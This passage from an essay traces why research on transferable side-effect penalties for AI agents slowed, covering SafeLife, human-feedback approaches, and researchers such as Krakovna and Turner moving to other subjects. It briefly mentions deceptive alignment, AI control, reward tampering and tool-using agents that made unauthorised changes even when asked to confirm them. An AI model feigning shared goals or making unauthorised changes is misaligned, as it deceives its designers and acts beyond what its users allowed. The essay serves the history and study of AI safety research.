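More realistic tests were missing too. On AXRP in May 2021, Krakovna said SafeLife was probably the most complex environment in which anyone had tested impact measures. She wanted to see basic experiments in simulated rooms with walls and objects, where an agent sees only part of its surroundings. The next step she described was getting attainable utility preservation to work in such a setting. This would test a penalty in a harder environment, but not whether it transfers to a new task.

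### Learning from people instead

Researchers could also have decided that learning human preferences in general made a separate penalty unnecessary. Amodei and Christiano, two of the six people who wrote the 2016 paper, also co-wrote a 2017 paper on reinforcement learning from human preferences. Lindner and colleagues cited the 2017 paper as evidence that agents can learn a task effectively by asking people, and suggested using the same approach to learn which side effects are acceptable.

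They also proposed that a high impact penalty should prompt the agent to ask its designer for feedback, instead of automatically discouraging the action. This could help when the task reward and the penalty conflict, as when a cooking robot has to break eggs. It would also reduce the need to transfer a complete definition of harm, because the agent could ask about unfamiliar cases on each new task.

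The objection to a separate penalty is that any useful one needs information about human preferences. On AXRP, Krakovna gave the example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not care if the water is ordinary, but the spill could matter if the water is special in some way. A penalty can distinguish these cases only if it includes information about what people value. Once a system has to learn that, it might as well learn the rest of people's preferences in the same way.

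Krakovna had answered this objection in an April 2019 online discussion, *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. She thought an impact measure might have to include human values to be useful, but would still be worthwhile if it were easier to obtain than a general account of those values. Her example was a method that infers what people care about from how they left their surroundings, with no further human input. Another possibility was to choose a broad sample of things people care about and rely on the agent to generalise from it.

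In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had doubts about how far an agent could generalise what it learned from human feedback. By 2021, Krakovna was also unsure whether learning a penalty would be easier than learning human values in general. The advantage she saw in a separate penalty was that people could inspect what the agent should avoid without having to disentangle it from the task, even if the penalty was learned from people.

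Krakovna also suggested something close to the 2016 proposal. A household assistant trained on many tasks would probably learn to represent features of objects internally, such as whether a vase is red or green. A designer could then define the penalty in terms of these features instead of the positions of molecules. The penalty would remain separate from the ordinary tasks that produced the features. She had not tried to implement this and did not know how practical it would be.

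The appeal of human feedback is well documented, but there is little evidence that it led researchers to stop working on transferred penalties. The two approaches are also compatible, since feedback can supply the labels for a penalty and training over several tasks can show whether the penalty generalises. The experiments with human feedback described earlier did not include training over several tasks.

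### Researchers who changed subject

Research on side effects depended on a small group of people, so a line of research could end if a few of them moved to other topics. Krakovna and colleagues thanked Turner, Wainwright, Armstrong and Rohin Shah for feedback on their 2020 paper. Wainwright also created SafeLife and co-wrote the SARL paper. Schimpf and Fluri later thanked Armstrong, Lindner and Turner.

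Turner had reservations by early 2020. In *Can we get impact measurement right?*, he gave several reasons why a good measure might be possible, including that changes to the design of attainable utility preservation had solved earlier problems and that there are many ways to measure an agent's power. But he was "not that excited about actually using impact measures to restrain advanced AI systems". He continued to publish on side effects until 2022 despite these reservations.

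On AXRP, Krakovna said that she was most excited about the conceptual side of the research, such as clarifying what impact and interference mean. She thought this would be useful even if nobody ever added an impact measure to an advanced system's reward. She also worried that a measure that seemed to work could give people a false sense of security and lead them to leave out better safeguards. A researcher with these priorities would have had less reason to run a long series of transfer experiments.

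Krakovna's later publications cover other subjects. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists the future-task paper in 2020, a joint paper on reward tampering in 2021, one on goal misgeneralisation in 2022 and one on power-seeking in 2023. Her undated profile for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists side effects among her past subjects. It gives her current focus as deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its designers' goals, and AI control, which aims to keep systems safe even if they do not share those goals. She gives no reason for the change.

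A move to language models is therefore only part of the explanation. Judging by the titles of her next papers, Krakovna first turned to other general problems in AI safety. Turner's later view does support the language-model explanation. By October 2024, he thought it rather quaint to worry that a robot would break vases to clean a floor faster. He had expected advanced AI to come from reinforcement learning and robotics, but models had learned general concepts from language. He found it hard to imagine such a model understanding that its owner wanted a clean room and still breaking the vases to save time, although it might break them by accident. He thought penalties might still be useful for language-model agents, but also that simply asking an agent to check before a drastic action might be enough.

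The experiments with tool-using agents give only partial support to that hope, since asking agents to confirm changes reduced unauthorised ones without eliminating them.

### What the dates suggest

More than four years passed between the 2016 suggestion and SARL, and language-model agents can't explain most of that delay. Krakovna and Turner were still developing hand-written penalties, and SafeLife did not exist until 2019. The explanations that best fit the early gap are therefore the unsolved problems with the formulas, the lack of a suitable test, and the absence of an algorithm or a source of labels in the 2016 paper.

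After 2021, researchers' moves to other subjects become a stronger explanation. SafeLife was available, and SARL had shown how to run a transfer experiment, but Krakovna had turned to other problems and Turner soon did too. Researchers who still wanted to share safety knowledge between tasks could use constraints or safety predictors without calling them side-effect penalties. The evidence that human feedback was a cause is weaker, because human feedback was already a serious alternative in 2017 and work on separate penalties continued for several years after that.
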